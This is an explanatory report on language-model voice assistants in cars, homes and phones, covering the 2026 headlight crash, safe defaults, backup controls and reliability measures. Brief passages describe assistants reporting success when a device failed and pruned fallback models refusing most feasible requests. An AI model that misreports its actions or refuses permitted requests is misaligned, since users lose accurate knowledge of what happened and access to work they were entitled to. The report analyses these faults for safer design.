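# Language-model assistants in cars, homes and phones: reliability and user oversight

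## How a spoken request becomes an action

A language-model assistant is a voice-controlled program that uses a large language model to turn ordinary speech into operations on a device, such as closing a car window or booking a restaurant table. Smart speakers could already switch on kitchen lights before BMW introduced its Intelligent Personal Assistant in 2018. Between 2024 and 2026, carmakers and technology companies began to replace lists of commands with language models.

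A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, and it then predicts, one fragment at a time, which text is likely to follow the text it receives. It produces both answers to questions and instructions to machines this way. In their paper on *Sasha*, an experimental smart-home assistant from the University of Texas at Austin, King, Yu and colleagues (2024) attribute the method's appeal to the training text, which covers so much of everyday life that a model can connect "cozy" with temperature, lighting and music even though nobody programmed the connection.

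An LLM outputs text, and other software has to act on that text, for example by turning on a heater. "Assistant" therefore means the whole product that the user talks to here: the speech recognition, the model, the device functions it can use and the voice that answers.

### The chain from wake word to reply

A small program listens continuously for a wake word and starts the assistant when it detects one. In a BMW the wake word is "Hey BMW" or just "BMW", according to BMW Group's *Milestone in in-car speech interaction thanks to AI integration* (2026). Google's help page for cars also lists tapping the microphone symbol and pressing a steering-wheel button. The assistant can miss a wake word or start when nobody meant to call it. People in a BMW, for example, may well say "BMW" to each other. Using a button avoids most of these errors.

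Speech recognition then converts the sound into a transcript. Road noise or a second speaker can turn "fifteen" into "fifty", and the model usually receives only the transcript, so it can't check the recording. Tests of the later steps often leave out such errors. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 202 written car scenarios, assuming that the transcript was accurate and that the car had supplied the speaker's role correctly, so its error rates exclude any speech-recognition errors. A real car may also have less information about the speaker. According to *BMW iX3 und Alexa+*, on the German car site Speedheads, the iX3's assistant relies on BMW software that can distinguish the driver's side from the passenger's side but can't tell voices apart.

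Next the model receives the request, together with a description of the situation. Afroze and colleagues write this input as *x* = (*c*, *s*, *v*, *T*), where *c* is the transcribed command, *s* the information about the speaker, *v* the state of the vehicle and *T* the set of available tools, which are the device functions the model can call. King and colleagues used a similar input for the home, with a short instruction ("You are an AI that controls a smart home"), the user's command, and a list of rooms, devices, sensors and settings in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields. Commercial assistants also carry over earlier conversation. In an example from BMW Group's *A Milestone for Human-Vehicle Interaction*, a driver asks where the world's most famous painting hangs and then says "Take me there!", which makes sense only if the input still includes the Louvre. According to Speedheads,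 this memory lasts about 24 hours, even for drivers without an Amazon account.

The package may contain errors before the model does anything. The recorded state may be out of date, or "there" may point to the wrong place in yesterday's conversation. Names also matter. King and colleagues explain that the model builds its plan from the names of rooms, devices and settings, because those names link a device to a human purpose. For example, the model can connect a device called "lamp" with reading, but it can't tell from the name "plug 3" that a socket feeds an electric heater that could warm a cold user.

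To act on a request, the model must include a tool call in its answer, which is a structured instruction to a device function, such as `set_temperature(21)`. The model can pick the wrong function, or the right one with a wrong value. In one scenario from Afroze and colleagues, a driver says "Set the temperature to 72 degrees", which is mild in Fahrenheit but impossible in Celsius. The model can also produce output that the receiving software cannot parse. Afroze and colleagues asked for decisions in a fixed JSON structure, not for live tool calls, but the requirement is comparable. Gemini Flash, a fast Google model, broke the structure in 8.9% of its answers. Three of the other four models never did, and the fourth did so in 0.5%.

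The call goes to a device controller, which is conventional software of the same kind that responds when somebody turns a knob. The controller may apply an interlock, a fixed rule that blocks an action in a given state regardless of the model's output. Errors at this stage are ordinary mechanical and electronic faults. For example, a window motor can jam, a lamp can lose its network connection, or the controller can accept the instruction and return no result.

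The result, if there is one, goes back to the model, which writes a reply for a synthetic voice to speak. If the controller reported a failure but the reply reports a success, the user will wrongly believe the request was carried out. Long replies also take up the user's attention, and drivers complain about talkative assistants. Users also can't tell from the voice where an answer came from. In the setup Volkswagen described in 2024, its IDA assistant forwards questions it cannot answer to ChatGPT, and the driver hears the reply in the familiar Volkswagen voice.

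Much of this chain may run on a remote server, so a lost data connection can interrupt it partway through. Mercedes-Benz's *Next Generation in-car intelligence* (2026) announced a partnership with Liquid AI to run speech and language models on the car's own hardware in North America, with a first production deployment targeted for the second half of 2026. The local models are meant to complement the cloud-based ones.

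### Fixed commands and free wording

Older assistants used a matcher instead of a language model to interpret requests. For each function, developers wrote an entry, called an intent, with sample phrases containing blanks to fill, such as "set the temperature to [number]" or "close the [driver's or passenger's] window". If a request matched an intent, the assistant carried out the one action attached to it; otherwise, it apologized. *Mercedes shifts from “voice commands” to “agentic copilots”* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Mercedes-Benz has described its older MBUX system as good at about 20 predefined tasks and brittle beyond them.

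In homes, users added missing commands themselves, for example by programming "it's party time" to change the lights and start the stereo. King and colleagues cite a count of around 3,000 smart-home routines on IFTTT ("If This Then That", a service that links an event to an action), which people had installed nearly 2 million times in total. Before anyone replaced the matcher, researchers also tried to make it handle more requests. One earlier system that King and colleagues discuss used a grammar of household goals, so that "the blinds are too low" raised the blinds. It could not handle "make it cozy in here", because the actions needed differ from room to room.

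With an LLM, the user no longer has to learn predefined commands, which BMW Group says are "no longer necessary". The user can also make several requests in one sentence. Speedheads gives the example of a driver who asks for a route to Münster-Osnabrück airport with stops for bread rolls and charging, then changes the order and adds an electronics shop, and gets a new route each time. A BMW software update in November 2026 improved the assistant's handling of several requests at once, according to *BMW's latest over-the-air update adds 24 functions to its cars* (Ashby, 2026).

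With a matcher, the same recognised words led to the same action each time, but with an LLM they may not. The LLM's input also includes the vehicle state and the earlier conversation, so it can differ even when the words are identical. Models also commonly choose each fragment of text partly at random from among the likely ones. Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, which Afroze and colleagues set to zero for all five models to reduce the variation. The model itself can also change while the car stays the same. *Gemini OTA Update for Google built-in*, a notice in General Motors' technical publication GM TechLink, describes Google's Gemini replacing the older Google Assistant through an over-the-air update, a software change sent to a product over its data connection after sale. A driver who had found phrases that worked with the old assistant had no assurance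 that each would do the same thing afterwards.

When the matcher failed, it did nothing, which was irritating and easy to notice. An LLM can nearly always produce a plausible continuation, so it typically fails by taking a reasonable-looking action that the user did not want. That risk is clearly worth accepting if it lets people ask for a change in cabin temperature in their own words. It is less clearly worth accepting for a door lock, where a driver loses little by having to remember one exact phrase.

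### "I'm cold" in a car and in a home

A matcher can do little with "I'm cold", because the sentence names no device or setting. Current car assistants accept such sentences. Carsales, an Australian car site, gives "I'm too cold" as a command for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*, product manager Agnihotri (2026) writes that saying "It's foggy and freezing in here" makes Gemini turn up the heat and switch on the defroster. According to Speedheads, saying "there's a draught" in German closes the window in the iX3.

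Suppose a driver says "I'm cold." The model receives the transcript and the vehicle state, which shows that the cabin is at 17 degrees, the driver's window is partly open, the seat heating is off and the car is moving at 60 km/h. It can call functions for temperature, seat heating, windows and the defroster. The model might issue `set_temperature(22)`, close the window, or do both, and the request doesn't specify which. Google's example sentence is easier to interpret because the word "foggy" points to the defroster. If the model raises the temperature but leaves the window open, the driver is still cold even though every step in processing the request worked.

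At home, the assistant has less context for interpreting the same two words. Unlike a car, a house has several rooms, and the speaker may be in a different room from the device that should respond. Heating a room can take half an hour, so the user can't tell immediately whether the request worked. The new setting also affects other people in the home. In King and colleagues' prototype, the model would receive the sentence with a list of devices and return a plan, such as a new value for the living-room thermostat, with a short explanation. The prompt includes an instruction to return a status of "failure" if the home has no relevant device. This instruction can be hard to follow. In a home with lamps but no controllable heating, a model could propose a warm orange light, which is creative but wouldn't warm the user.

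King and colleagues also distinguish immediate goals, such as "I'm cold", from persistent ones, such as "I'm always cold in the morning", which call for a routine. For persistent goals, their prototype returned a trigger and an action, such as turning on the heating when a bedroom sensor reading falls below 18 degrees. A mistake in a routine repeats every morning without a new request, rather than happening once as it would in an immediate plan.

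### How a phone agent works through a task

An assistant can warm a car's cabin with one or two tool calls, but booking a table for Friday evening takes more because it has to find a restaurant, look up free times, choose one, enter the number of guests and submit the booking. A phone agent is an assistant that carries out tasks like this inside a phone's apps, which it can do in two ways.

If the app's developer has provided an interface for assistants, the agent calls named functions, perhaps `find_tables("Friday", 2)` and then `book_table("19:30")`, and gets structured answers back. The set-up in the car is similar. The agent can use only the functions that developers have chosen to offer. According to Google's help page for cars, an app must support integration with Gemini or Google Assistant for a user to operate it by voice. Speedheads reports that drivers of the iX3 can reserve restaurant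 tables by voice through the booking service OpenTable.

Without such an interface, the agent can use the screen as a person would. The phone sends the model a screenshot, or the list of buttons and text fields that the operating system keeps for blind users' screen readers. The model returns an instruction to tap a certain point, type a word or scroll. The phone carries it out and sends the updated screen, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without completing it. This works with almost any app, but a redesigned menu or an advertisement that slides over a button can make the agent tap the wrong place, and the next step then starts from the wrong screen. Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of twelve steps succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task would succeed about 69% of the time.

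The two methods also differ in how easily a maker can limit them. The phone can recognise `book_table` by its name and require the user's approval before running it. On the screen, opening a menu and paying a bill are both taps, so software meant to allow the first and block the second has to determine what each tap would do.

### Reading, acting and taking back

A reading tool reports the state of a device without changing it, while an acting tool changes something. "What's my current battery level?", one of Agnihotri's examples, needs only a reading tool, as does a question that Gemini answers from the owner's manual. Replying to a text message needs an acting tool. A single conversation can need both, as when the assistant finds a nearby charger (reading) and then sets the navigation to drive there (acting).

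Requests that only read information are safer than those that change something on the device, but they can still cause harm. A driver may act on a wrong answer, and Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for critical information or safety-related matters while driving. Everyone in the car can also hear a message that is read aloud. However, a wrong answer does not itself change the device, and the user can check it against the dashboard.

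For tools that take actions, a good deal depends on whether the user can undo the action. A temperature setting is easy to reverse. A sent message or a completed payment usually is not, and a restaurant booking falls in between, depending on the cancellation terms. The circumstances matter as well as the function. A user can relock a door that the assistant unlocked by mistake, but cannot undo what somebody did while it was open. A driver can turn the headlights back on with one switch, but losing them on a dark road is still dangerous, as the headlight crash of February 2026 showed. Distance also matters. Speedheads mentions that an iX3 driver can switch on the coffee machine at home from the road. The driver can presumably switch it off too, but cannot see whether a cup is in place.

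### What is on sale in late 2026

It is hard to tell from a car's feature list what a language model in the car may operate. By Volkswagen's 2024 description, its assistant IDA controls the infotainment, navigation and climate systems, while ChatGPT receives only the questions IDA does not handle, anonymously, and has no access to vehicle data. If a driver says "I'm cold", any change in heating comes from IDA. Mercedes-Benz began with a similar arrangement. Press material carried by The AutoMag presents ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing search as a "knowledge feature" in the MBUX voice assistant. The newer MBUX Virtual Assistant, according to a Mercedes-Benz factsheet, selects among several AI agents to suit the context, and Mercedes-Benz uses an agent from Google Cloud for conversations about navigation. BMW links speech to vehicle functions through Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant, which combines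 more than 70 language models according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon to integrate next-gen Alexa model into BMW cars*.

In January 2026, BMW announced a start in the second half of the year. But BMW Group's *BMW bringt KI-gestützte Sprachinteraktion erstmals auf Deutsch* (2026), a press release of 7 May, gives mid-April as the start date for new iX3s in Germany.

| Assistant | Availability | Functions that the maker or a reviewer names | Source |
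|---|---|---|---|
| BMW Intelligent Personal Assistant with Alexa+ | New iX3 in Germany from mid-April 2026; existing iX3s from end of May; other models with Operating System 9 or X in stages from the second half of 2026 | Routes with several stops; music with an Amazon account; windows and climate control | BMW Group; Speedheads for windows and climate |
| Alexa+ services reached from the iX3 | 2026 | Coffee machine at home; restaurant reservations | Speedheads |
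| Mercedes-Benz MBUX Virtual Assistant | Current CLA | Navigation and sightseeing questions; general knowledge; cabin temperature | Mercedes-Benz; Carsales for temperature |
| Volkswagen IDA with ChatGPT | ID. models, new Golf, Tiguan and Passat, as described in 2024 | IDA: infotainment, navigation, climate. ChatGPT: general questions only | Volkswagen |
| Gemini in cars with Google built-in | Rollout from 30 April 2026, in US English first | Heating and defroster; navigation; messages; radio and music; battery level; owner's manual | Agnihotri |

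Gemini is also available in cars through Android Auto, which shows apps from the driver's phone on the car's screen. 9to5Google distinguishes this from the built-in version, which is tied to the particular vehicle and has enhanced voice controls for it. In Israel, Dubi Ben Gedalyahu (2026) reported in September, in *הבינה המלאכותית נכנסת לרכב* ("Artificial intelligence enters the car"), that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, speaks Hebrew in Teslas and that Gemini is arriving in Renaults.

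Makers' own pages are a poor guide to the limits of these products. BMW Group refers to "relevant vehicle functions" and gives route planning as an example, but provides no full list. Google says settings and functions may vary by manufacturer, region and data plan. Lists of functions also go out of date quickly because BMW sends out updates two or three times a year, as Ashby reports, and 16 million of its cars can now receive them.

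## When a command goes wrong: the headlight crash of February 2026 and the means of recovery

On 25 February 2026, the voice assistant in an electric Lynk & Co Z20 turned off the car's headlights on a dark highway in China when asked to turn off an interior reading light. Attempts to turn the headlights back on by voice failed, and the car hit a guardrail. Over the next two days, owners of other cars tried similar commands and learned what their own assistants could operate.

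Lynk & Co, which belongs to the Chinese carmaker Geely, launched the Z20 in late 2024 with an in-car system called LYNK Flyme Auto, according to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving*. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* notes that Lynk & Co sells the same car in Europe as the 02.

### What happened, and where the accounts differ

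In an early account published on 26 February, Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese news service, described a man driving at high speed in the early hours in a car less than a year old. He asked for the reading light to be turned off, and every light went off, inside and out. The highway had no streetlights, and he tried several times to get the lights back before hitting the guardrail on the right. CleanTechnica's *Cars Shouldn't Control Critical Safety Systems With Chatbots* gives the time as 1 a.m., and Gadget Review's *Voice Command Turns Car Into Death Trap on Chinese Highway* describes the driver shouting "turn on the lights!" at the assistant. Internet Info Agency reported on 27 February that nobody was injured.

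The basic facts are fairly secure. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) notes that a dashcam video shows the crash and that the maker has confirmed the incident. Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, apologized on the social network Weibo on 26 February. He said the company had already sent an over-the-air update, after which "headlights can only be turned off manually while the vehicle is in motion", as translated in Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026).

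The details are less certain, and reports disagree about who spoke. Most say it was the driver, but Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026), which does not name the brand, says a passenger triggered the command by accident. Ismail mentions occupants talking after the crash, so there may well have been a passenger, but that doesn't show whose voice the car picked up.

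The reports also differ on the wording of the command. Global Times gives it as "turn off the reading light", while Internet Info Agency's report of 1 March gives it as "turn off all reading lights", which the system took as "turn off all vehicle lights". The second wording implies a smaller error, because the system only had to drop the word "reading" rather than replace one lamp with every lamp in the car. None of these reports reproduces the car's transcript, so speech recognition may have garbled the sentence, or a later step may have misinterpreted a correct transcript.

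Accounts also differ on how the car responded when the driver asked for the lights back. InsideEVs quotes the reply as "operation could not be completed" and CleanTechnica as "This function is temporarily unavailable", which look like two translations of one Chinese message. Internet Info Agency reported on 27 February that the assistant did not respond to repeated attempts to wake it. These would be different faults, because an assistant that doesn't wake fails before it processes the request, whereas one that answers "unavailable" has probably understood the request and failed to carry it out. The Czech car site Auto.cz takes the second view in *Pozor na to, co v autě říkáte* ("Watch what you say in the car").

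The sources disagree most about the car's other controls. CleanTechnica writes that Lynk & Co had removed the physical headlight stalk, and Auto.cz writes that the light controls are in the touchscreen. But owners of the brand told Gasgoo about a workaround for this fault, pulling and holding the high-beam lever. Both accounts can be true if the Z20 has a lever for flashing the high beams and keeps the ordinary headlight switch on the screen. The owners may also have been driving other models.

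### Whether a language model was involved

None of these reports shows that a large language model interpreted the request. CleanTechnica calls the assistant a "chatbot" but gives no evidence for this. Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, told Global Times that the cause lay in voice recognition and control logic, which would fit both older assistants and those built on language models. An older assistant that matches requests to preset commands could easily have made this mistake if, for example, its developers wrote the command "turn off [which] lights" and had the blank default to "all" when the recognizer missed a word.

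The case still bears on assistants with language models because the later part of the chain is the same. Whichever program interpreted the sentence, the car's light controller received an instruction to switch off the headlights at highway speed in the dark and carried it out. A language model also accepts far more phrasings than a matcher, so developers can't list and test every sentence that might lead to that instruction. However, a model that receives the vehicle state has information that could help it interpret this request correctly, such as the speed, the hour and the reading light's location inside the cabin. That might make the error rarer, but the controller would still carry out the instruction when the error occurred.

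### What owners found in other cars

Owners began testing their cars on 26 February. Internet Info Agency's *Multiple Smart Car Brands Exposed for Voice-Activated Headlight Malfunction* (2026) collected results for five brands and customer service replies from some of the makers. Gasgoo adds that other models from the brand in the crash rejected the command while in Drive. The last column also includes a later step by Zeekr, another Geely brand, which Internet Info Agency reported on 8 March.

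| Car | What happened with a voice command | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Zeekr | "Turn off all lights" put out the headlights while driving | Customer service: voice control can normally do this only in Park. Zeekr later refined how its system handles vague commands and began a review of safety functions across its range |
| Deepal S05 | "Turn off all lights" put out the exterior lights | Customer service: "actual operation takes precedence" |
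| XPeng | Headlights went off only through a shortcut phrase that the user had set up | Customer service: the driver must switch off low beams by hand |
| Tesla | A prompt told the driver to park first | None reported |
| Xiaomi | Voice control worked only in Park | None reported |

Ismail and InsideEVs both relay a report from the news site CnEVPost that cars mostly blocked a direct order to turn off the headlights, but some models obeyed a broader order to turn off all the lights. This suggests that the makers had attached the block to the specific command rather than to the headlights themselves. Suppose the developers put a check in `headlights_off()`, but "turn off all lights" calls `all_lights_off()`, which sends an "off" instruction to every lamp, including the headlights. The check would never run. A check in the headlight controller would catch both commands, as well as any other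 wording the developers hadn't anticipated.

With XPeng's shortcut, the lights can go off even if the assistant understands the command correctly, because the user has chosen in advance a phrase that turns them off. Saying that phrase may be harmless in the garage where the user set it up but dangerous on the road.

These were informal tests by owners. The reports don't give the number of cars tested for each model or their software versions, so they can show that a fault existed but not how common it was. The reply from Zeekr's customer service contradicts what its owners found, unless the staff had only the direct command in mind. Deepal's reply seems to mean that drivers should go by what the car does, which is little help to drivers who want to know beforehand how it will respond. Gadget Review says that both Zeekr and Deepal issued fixes, but Internet Info Agency's report of 8 March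 mentions only Zeekr's.

### Three faults in one crash

The Z20 misread the request, had no interlock to keep the headlights on while the car was moving, and gave the driver no quick way to turn them back on. Fixing any one of these faults would probably have prevented the crash.

Makers can reduce misreadings but can't expect to eliminate them. Zhang told Global Times that voice recognition may need another five to ten years, or longer, to mature. The missing interlock is much easier to fix. Gasgoo considers such a check technically simple, other models of the same brand already had one, and Lynk & Co was able to supply it within about a day. Zhang also described the incident as a passing stage in the development of smart cars, not a failure of product quality. That is a fair description of a misheard word, but it is hard to accept for the missing interlock.

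Lynk & Co's update added the interlock, while Zeekr changed its handling of vague commands to address the misreading. None of the reports describes a change to what happens when a driver asks for the lights back. After the update, a voice command shouldn't turn off a Z20's headlights on the road. But a wrong tap in a screen menu or a software fault still could, and the driver would need a way to turn them back on just as urgently.

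This fault is so serious because restoring the headlights by voice takes time. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second. A spoken request, from wake word to answer, takes perhaps five seconds, during which the car travels about 140 metres. After two failed attempts, it has gone nearly 280 metres in darkness. A driver who can turn the lights back on with a lever in one second travels about 28 metres in the dark.

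The Z20 also accepted an instruction that made the car more dangerous and rejected the one that would have made it safe again. Restoring a safe state should be easier than leaving it. A maker can test for this with little effort by trying every tool that acts on the car, in each state where the car allows it, and then immediately asking for the reverse. If "headlights off" works at 100 km/h and "headlights on" doesn't, both results are faults.

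CleanTechnica asks why the assistant could control the headlights at all, and argues for the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its job. This is a convincing argument against letting drivers switch the headlights off by voice while driving. It is a weaker argument for removing the assistant's access altogether, because a driver who can't find the switch in the dark would be glad of a voice command that turns the lights on. The assistant can be given access to turn the headlights on but not off.

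### Safe default states

A safe default state is the state a device enters or stays in when a command is unclear or a component fails. The maker picks the state that does the least harm if nobody steps in.

The safe state for an oven is off, because an oven left on unattended can start a fire, while one that switches itself off ruins a meal. Headlights on a car moving at night are safer left on. Turning them off by mistake can leave the driver unable to see the road, while leaving them on by mistake uses a little electricity. The safe states differ because cutting the power stops the oven's dangerous heat but also stops the light that protects people on the road.

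The right default can also change with the situation. Headlights can safely default to "off" once the car is parked in a garage. A heating system can safely shut down in July, but in a hard frost the pipes may burst, so a thermostat that loses contact with its assistant should hold a low temperature instead of shutting down. A door lock's default must keep people outside from getting in while still letting people inside get out. For a phone agent partway through a booking, the safe default is to stop before it submits a payment.

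A Volvo Cars owner's manual describes a good default. The driver can turn the lights off only when the car is parked, and automatic mode comes on when the car starts driving. According to Auto.cz, drivers of Volvo's electric models can operate the headlights only through the central display, so these cars lack the physical switch that critics of the Z20 wanted. A misread command still can't cause what happened in the Z20, because the lights can't be turned off while the car is being driven.

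An unclear command and a failed component call for slightly different defaults. When it is unclear which lights a person means, the assistant should normally leave them as they are. That default alone would have kept the Z20's headlights on. When a component fails, the device may already be in a bad state, so leaving it as it is may not be enough. A carmaker can program the headlight controller to switch on the low beams if it stops receiving messages from the rest of the car, so the lights come on even without a correct command or a working assistant.

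### A second control path

A default may be wrong, or the user may need a different setting. In either case, the user needs a second control path, a way of operating the device that doesn't depend on the part that failed.

Voice commands and touchscreen menus often run on the same infotainment computer, so one fault can disable both. Auto.cz warns that if the Z20's system froze, the driver couldn't control the headlights at all. As a hypothetical example, if voice control and a separately wired switch each fail once in 1,000 attempts, independently, both fail together about once in a million. If both depend on one computer that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the driver loses both about once in 1,000, however many controls run through it.

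Gasgoo explains that in older cars, pressing the headlight switch closed an electrical circuit. In many newer cars, the switch, the screen and the assistant all send requests to a central computer, which controls the lamps. A buyer can't tell from the driver's seat which design a car uses. The newer design lets manufacturers add functions through software, but even a physical button may then depend on the computer that has just failed.

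Owners told Gasgoo that when the assistant was no help, they could force some light onto the road by holding the high-beam lever. This helped, but it kept one hand busy and could dazzle oncoming drivers, and owners still had to restart the system to get normal lighting back. Only people who had already experienced the fault knew about the trick. A useful backup control has to work immediately, be easy to find by hand in the dark, and appear in the manual.

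Homes usually still have controls that work without the assistant, because the assistant was added after the house was built. A wall switch still works the ceiling light, and a key still opens many smart locks. Owners lose these backups when they replace the switch with a wireless button that relies on the same hub as the assistant, or leave the key inside the house. On a phone, the user can generally open the app and finish the task by hand, if the agent has left it in a state the user can understand.

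Regulators had started to push carmakers back towards physical controls before the Z20 crashed. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft mandatory national standard on 12 February 2026, 13 days before the crash, according to a timeline in Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). The draft prohibits shifting gear by touchscreen alone and requires separate physical buttons for a number of essential functions, which Internet Info Agency's report of 8 March lists as including turn signals and windscreen wipers. Internet Info Agency's earlier report, on 2 March, describes the new Chinese standards as a response to the crash, but Caixin Global's dates contradict this for the draft. Caixin Global still described the standard as a draft on 2 March, and it does not bind anyone until the ministry issues the final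 version.

Euro NCAP, the European organization that tests new cars and gives them star ratings for safety, can't forbid a design, but it can influence carmakers because they want its five-star rating. In 2024 it announced that, under the protocol that took effect in January 2026, cars would need physical controls for turn signals, hazard lights, horn, wipers and the emergency call to earn full marks.

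Headlights are not on Euro NCAP's list of five functions or among those named in the Chinese reports. If the final rules follow those lists, a carmaker could satisfy both and still keep the headlight switch on a screen. The rules make it more likely that a driver with a frozen display can signal, wipe the windscreen and call for help, but they would not by themselves have let the Z20's driver turn his headlights back on.

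### When the connection fails

If an assistant loses its connection or the remote server goes down, the effect on the user depends on when this happens.

If the request never reaches the server, nothing happens and the user gets an error message or silence, which is annoying but easy to understand. It is more confusing if the connection drops after the server has sent the tool call but before the spoken reply arrives. The device has acted, but the user hears nothing and repeats the request. Repeating "set the heating to 21 degrees" does no harm, but repeating "make it two degrees warmer" leaves the room four degrees warmer. Developers can prevent this by numbering each request, so that the controller ignores a number it has already handled, or by having the model turn every relative request into a fixed value first.

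The connection can also drop in the middle of a plan. Someone says "good night" and the assistant turns off the lights, but it loses contact before it locks the front door. The dark house looks as if the routine has finished. If the server sends the whole plan to a hub in the home before anything starts, the hub can complete it alone. Otherwise, the assistant can at least lock the door before it turns off the lights, so that an interruption leaves the less important job undone.

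A large outage on 20 October 2025 showed how much a home assistant can depend on distant computers. A fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted many internet services, including Amazon's own assistant, Alexa. Speakers stopped answering requests, and some users found that alarms they had already set did not work, even though the speakers have the clock and loudspeaker that an alarm needs. Amazon traced the fault to the automated system that manages the network addresses of one of its databases. A maker can't do much during a cloud outage, but it can decide beforehand which functions will work without the cloud. Alarms, timers, locks, heating and lights are sensible candidates.

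The case is stronger still for cars, which regularly drive through tunnels and areas without coverage. None of the reports on the Z20 attributes the "unavailable" message to a lost connection. But a driver who gets such a message can't tell a lost connection from a blocked function or a software fault, and trying again a minute later is worthwhile only if the connection was lost. The reply could name a control that still works.

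### A smaller model as a fallback

One way to handle a lost connection is to keep a smaller language model on the device. Mercedes-Benz plans to run local models on the car's hardware alongside the cloud. A car or a speaker has much less memory than a data centre, so developers have to start with a small model or compress a larger one. One way to compress a model is pruning, which removes parts of a trained network that seem to contribute little.

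In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) in Amazon's Alexa group measured what models lose when they are pruned. They pruned four models from the Qwen family by different amounts, retrained them on about 50,000 smart-home examples and tested them on more than 19,500 requests. Three of the models were dense, meaning they use the whole network for every fragment of text. The fourth was a mixture of experts, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few at a time.

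With 10% of a dense model removed, accuracy fell by less than 0.6 points in seven of the eight combinations of model and pruning method, but it fell steeply with further pruning. Removing 70% of the experts from the mixture-of-experts model cut its size from 35 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) to about 12.5 billion and hardly changed its accuracy. At two bytes per parameter, the pruned model still takes up about 25 gigabytes, which might fit in an expensive car but not in a cheap speaker. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how fast the pruned models respond, which matters on modest hardware.

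The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. Zhang and colleagues split each action into four parts. In "dim the bedroom light to 50", the operation is "set", the device is the bedroom light, the argument is brightness and the value is 50. When half of a dense model was pruned, accuracy fell by an average of 24.2 points for the device, 21.1 for the operation, 20.7 for the value and 14.5 for the argument. The gap between device and operation is modest, but it suggests that heavy pruning is somewhat more likely to make a model lose the correct device than the correct operation. The Z20 also got the device wrong when it turned off the wrong lights.

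Heavy pruning also made models refuse feasible requests. Before pruning, the smallest dense model wrongly refused 7.7% of the feasible requests in HomeBench, a public test set that mixes possible and impossible commands. Removing half the model raised that figure to 56.2% under one pruning method and 80.8% under another. The model pruned by the second method also refused 99.9% of the impossible requests. A maker who tested this fallback only on impossible requests would therefore find it almost perfect, even though it refuses four out of five feasible ones and could refuse "headlights on" from a driver who has lost the headlights.

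Pruning reduced accuracy most on requests that were only partly possible, such as an order to switch on a lamp and a fan in a room without a fan. Accuracy on these requests fell by about 10 points for each further 10% of pruning. Even where average accuracy held steady, different requests succeeded in different versions. Across ten versions of the mixture of experts, from the full model to one with 90% of its experts removed, 14.1% of HomeBench requests succeeded in some versions and failed in others. If a car switches between a large model online and a small one offline, a familiar command may stop working in a tunnel, even if the two models have nearly the same score.

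Zhang and colleagues tested only Qwen models, on written requests, so their percentages won't apply directly to another maker's car. The steep drop and the false refusals are still good reasons to test a fallback separately from the main model, with commands it should accept as well as commands it should reject.

The most urgent commands may not need a language model. A simple program that matches exact phrases is predictable, fits easily into a car's own memory and works without a connection. It could handle "headlights on", "stop the window" and "unlock the doors" when the car is standing still, while the small language model handles the temperature and the radio. Drivers would have to remember a few phrases, so the physical switch would still be the better way to recover for anyone who forgets them in the dark.

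## Working once and working every time

A language model can respond differently to the same request on another day. If a driver has once turned the headlights back on by voice, that success is weak evidence that the same words will work the next time, though the driver will expect them to. To measure how dependable an assistant is, researchers therefore give it each task several times and count the results in two ways.

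### Pass@k and Pass^k

Pass@k is the share of tasks that an assistant solves in at least one of k attempts. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the share that it solves in all k:

Pass@k = tasks with at least one success in k attempts ÷ all tasks

Pass^k = tasks with k successes in k attempts ÷ all tasks

Suppose a tester gives a car assistant three requests, three times each.

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Counts for Pass@3 | Counts for Pass^3 |
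|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the driver's window | Solved | Solved | Solved | Yes | Yes |
| Find a charger on the route | Solved | Failed | Failed | Yes | No |
| Email my arrival time to Anna | Failed | Failed | Failed | No | No |

Pass@3 is two out of three, or 67%, and Pass^3 is one out of three, or 33%. The ordinary success rate, four of nine attempts, lies between them at 44%. With a single attempt per task, all three figures would be the same.

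Pass@k comes from programming, where one success can be enough: a developer can generate ten versions of a program, run tests on each and keep one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced Pass^k for customer-service agents, which deal with a great many callers and have to treat each of them correctly. They also gave formulas for estimating both measures from a larger number of attempts. If an assistant solves a task in *c* of *n* attempts, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* items out of *n*, the estimates for that task are:

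Pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

If 8 of 10 attempts succeed, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three attempts contain only successes, so Pass^3 is about 47%. Pass@3 is 100%, because with only two failures every group of three includes a success.

The right measure for a household or a driver depends on what happens when the assistant fails. If a speaker doesn't react to "set a timer for ten minutes", the user repeats the request and loses a few seconds, so Pass@2 describes the timer's reliability fairly well. But if the assistant sends a message to the wrong Anna, a correct second attempt doesn't retract the first message. Retrying also requires the user to notice the failure, which is hard when the speaker confirms a timer it never set.

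### Small error rates in daily use

An assistant that carries out 98% of commands correctly will get through only about 67% of days without an error if a household gives it 20 commands a day and errors are independent (0.98 to the 20th power is about 0.67). In a month of 600 commands, the household can expect about 12 errors. If the assistant carries out 99% of commands correctly, about 82% of days will be error-free. For 99% of days to be error-free, it can fail only about once in 2,000 commands.

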